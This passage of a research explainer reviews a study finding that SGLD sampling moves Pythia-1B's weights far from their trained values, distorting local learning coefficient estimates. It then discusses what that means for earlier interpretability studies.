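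On natural text, reducing each component's output by 1% gave almost the same correlation (0.19) as removing the component completely, so the large size of the ablation doesn't explain the disagreement. A more likely reason is that the Fisher trace adds up the effects of all weight directions, while ablation tests only one.

A smaller experiment connected the geometry with a component's function. The researchers randomly changed the weights of a layer 14 head that helps choose the closing bracket, then kept only the part of the resulting output change that lay along the three answer directions. On artificial strings, this part produced a KL divergence 67% as large as the full change did, while random sets of 94 directions preserved only 3% to 4%. On natural text, the answer directions preserved just 5%. The experiment used eight sampled weight settings for each kind of text and depended on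 answer directions the researchers had already identified.

### How far SGLD moves the weights

Ji and colleagues first ran the usual SGLD estimator on every component and found its samples didn't stay near the trained weights. They examined this closely in five components and the full model at four checkpoints, with two sampling chains for each. The runs included a setup based on a standard library for LLC estimation, with a spring stiffness γ of 100.

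| Settings | Median movement relative to typical weight size | Chains that ended inside the region | Median KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sweep, γ at most 0.1 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 3.28 |
| Library settings, step size 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.56 |
| Library settings, step size 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.20 |
| Very strong spring, γ = 10⁶ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 0.00016 |

The weights move this far because of the noise. Over 160 steps with a step size of 10⁻⁵, noise alone moves each weight by about √(160 × 10⁻⁵), or 0.04, which is about three times the typical size of a weight in Pythia-1B.

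In the original sweep, the noise in each step was about 100,000 times larger than the gradient term. At the final checkpoint, sampling the full model raised its average loss from 1.4 to 10.6 nats. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would give about 10.8.

When the sampler damages the model this badly, the LLC estimate becomes misleading. The estimate is nβ times the difference between the sampled loss and the trained loss, so if the sampled loss is always near 10, it rises during training simply because the trained loss falls. In the original sweep, the full-model estimate correlated at about 0.99 with the negative of the trained loss, though the relationship was much weaker after step 2,000.

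With the library settings, the estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, because the sampler found weights with a lower loss than the trained ones. The choice of task contributed to this, since the loss counted only closing brackets, whereas Pythia-1B often predicts opening ones, so the trained weights were not at a minimum of that loss. This should be less of a problem for estimates on ordinary text.

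A stronger spring can keep the weights in the region, but only if γ is about 700,000. At that stiffness the loss barely affects the samples, which mostly reflect the shape of the spring. The researchers therefore constrained the weights to the region directly instead of tuning the sampler.

A sampler can leave the region even when it is working correctly. At nβ = 636, one of the library settings tested, a perfect sampler would raise the loss by λ/636 on average, where λ is the component's LLC. That is more than 0.02 nats for any component with an LLC above about 13. Stronger evidence of failure is that noise dominated the original sweep and the library settings gave negative estimates.

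### What this means for earlier estimates

Ji and colleagues didn't rerun the earlier studies, but dividing an LLC estimate by nβ gives the average rise in loss during sampling, which indicates how far the sampling strayed from the trained model. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 for the Pythia models and reported LLCs in the hundreds. Even an estimate of 100 implies a rise of 3.3 nats, 33 times the limit in Ji and colleagues' study. An estimate of 300 implies a rise of 10 nats, which would make a trained model worse than uniform guessing.

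These estimates therefore seem to measure how the models respond to severe damage rather than the geometry close to their trained weights. The falling training loss could also explain part of the estimates' rise during training. The link that Urdshals and colleagues found between the LLC and compressibility therefore needs the trained loss as a new control. If the trained loss predicts compressibility just as well, the LLC adds little to the prediction.

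The sampler finding doesn't affect the definition of the learning coefficient, the theorems about it, or Hitchcock and Hoogland's tests on deep linear networks, where its exact values are known. Urdshals and colleagues used a preconditioned sampler, the kind that did best in those tests, but the size of their estimates suggests that it didn't preserve the Pythia models' predictions.

Many of the empirical results in smaller transformers can also hold under a different explanation. Wang and colleagues identified types of attention head from attention patterns and ablations, so the match between those types and the rLLC curves doesn't depend on how far the sampler moved. If it moved a long way, the curves would show how each head responds to large disturbances, which could still help tell heads apart. The same applies to compression, because rounding the weights until the loss rises by 0.5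 nats is also a large disturbance.

Some evidence suggests that large disturbances carry information that local geometry does not. In Ji and colleagues' original sweep, the SGLD estimates tracked how accurately a probe could read the distance to the last open bracket, with a partial correlation of 0.46, and no local measure did. However, changes in the estimates and in the probe's accuracy from one checkpoint to the next had a correlation of only 0.02, so the two may share little more than a gradual trend.

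The SGLD estimates also ranked components in nearly the same order on artificial and natural text, with a median correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.35 for ablation effects. This consistency suggests that the estimates mostly reflect general sensitivity to damage rather than a component's role in matching brackets.

There seems to be no published reply to the study yet. The most useful reply would report how far the weights moved and how much the loss rose in the earlier experiments, including those on the two-layer model. It could then repeat the bracket comparison with a preconditioned sampler, on other tasks and in models other than Pythia-1B.
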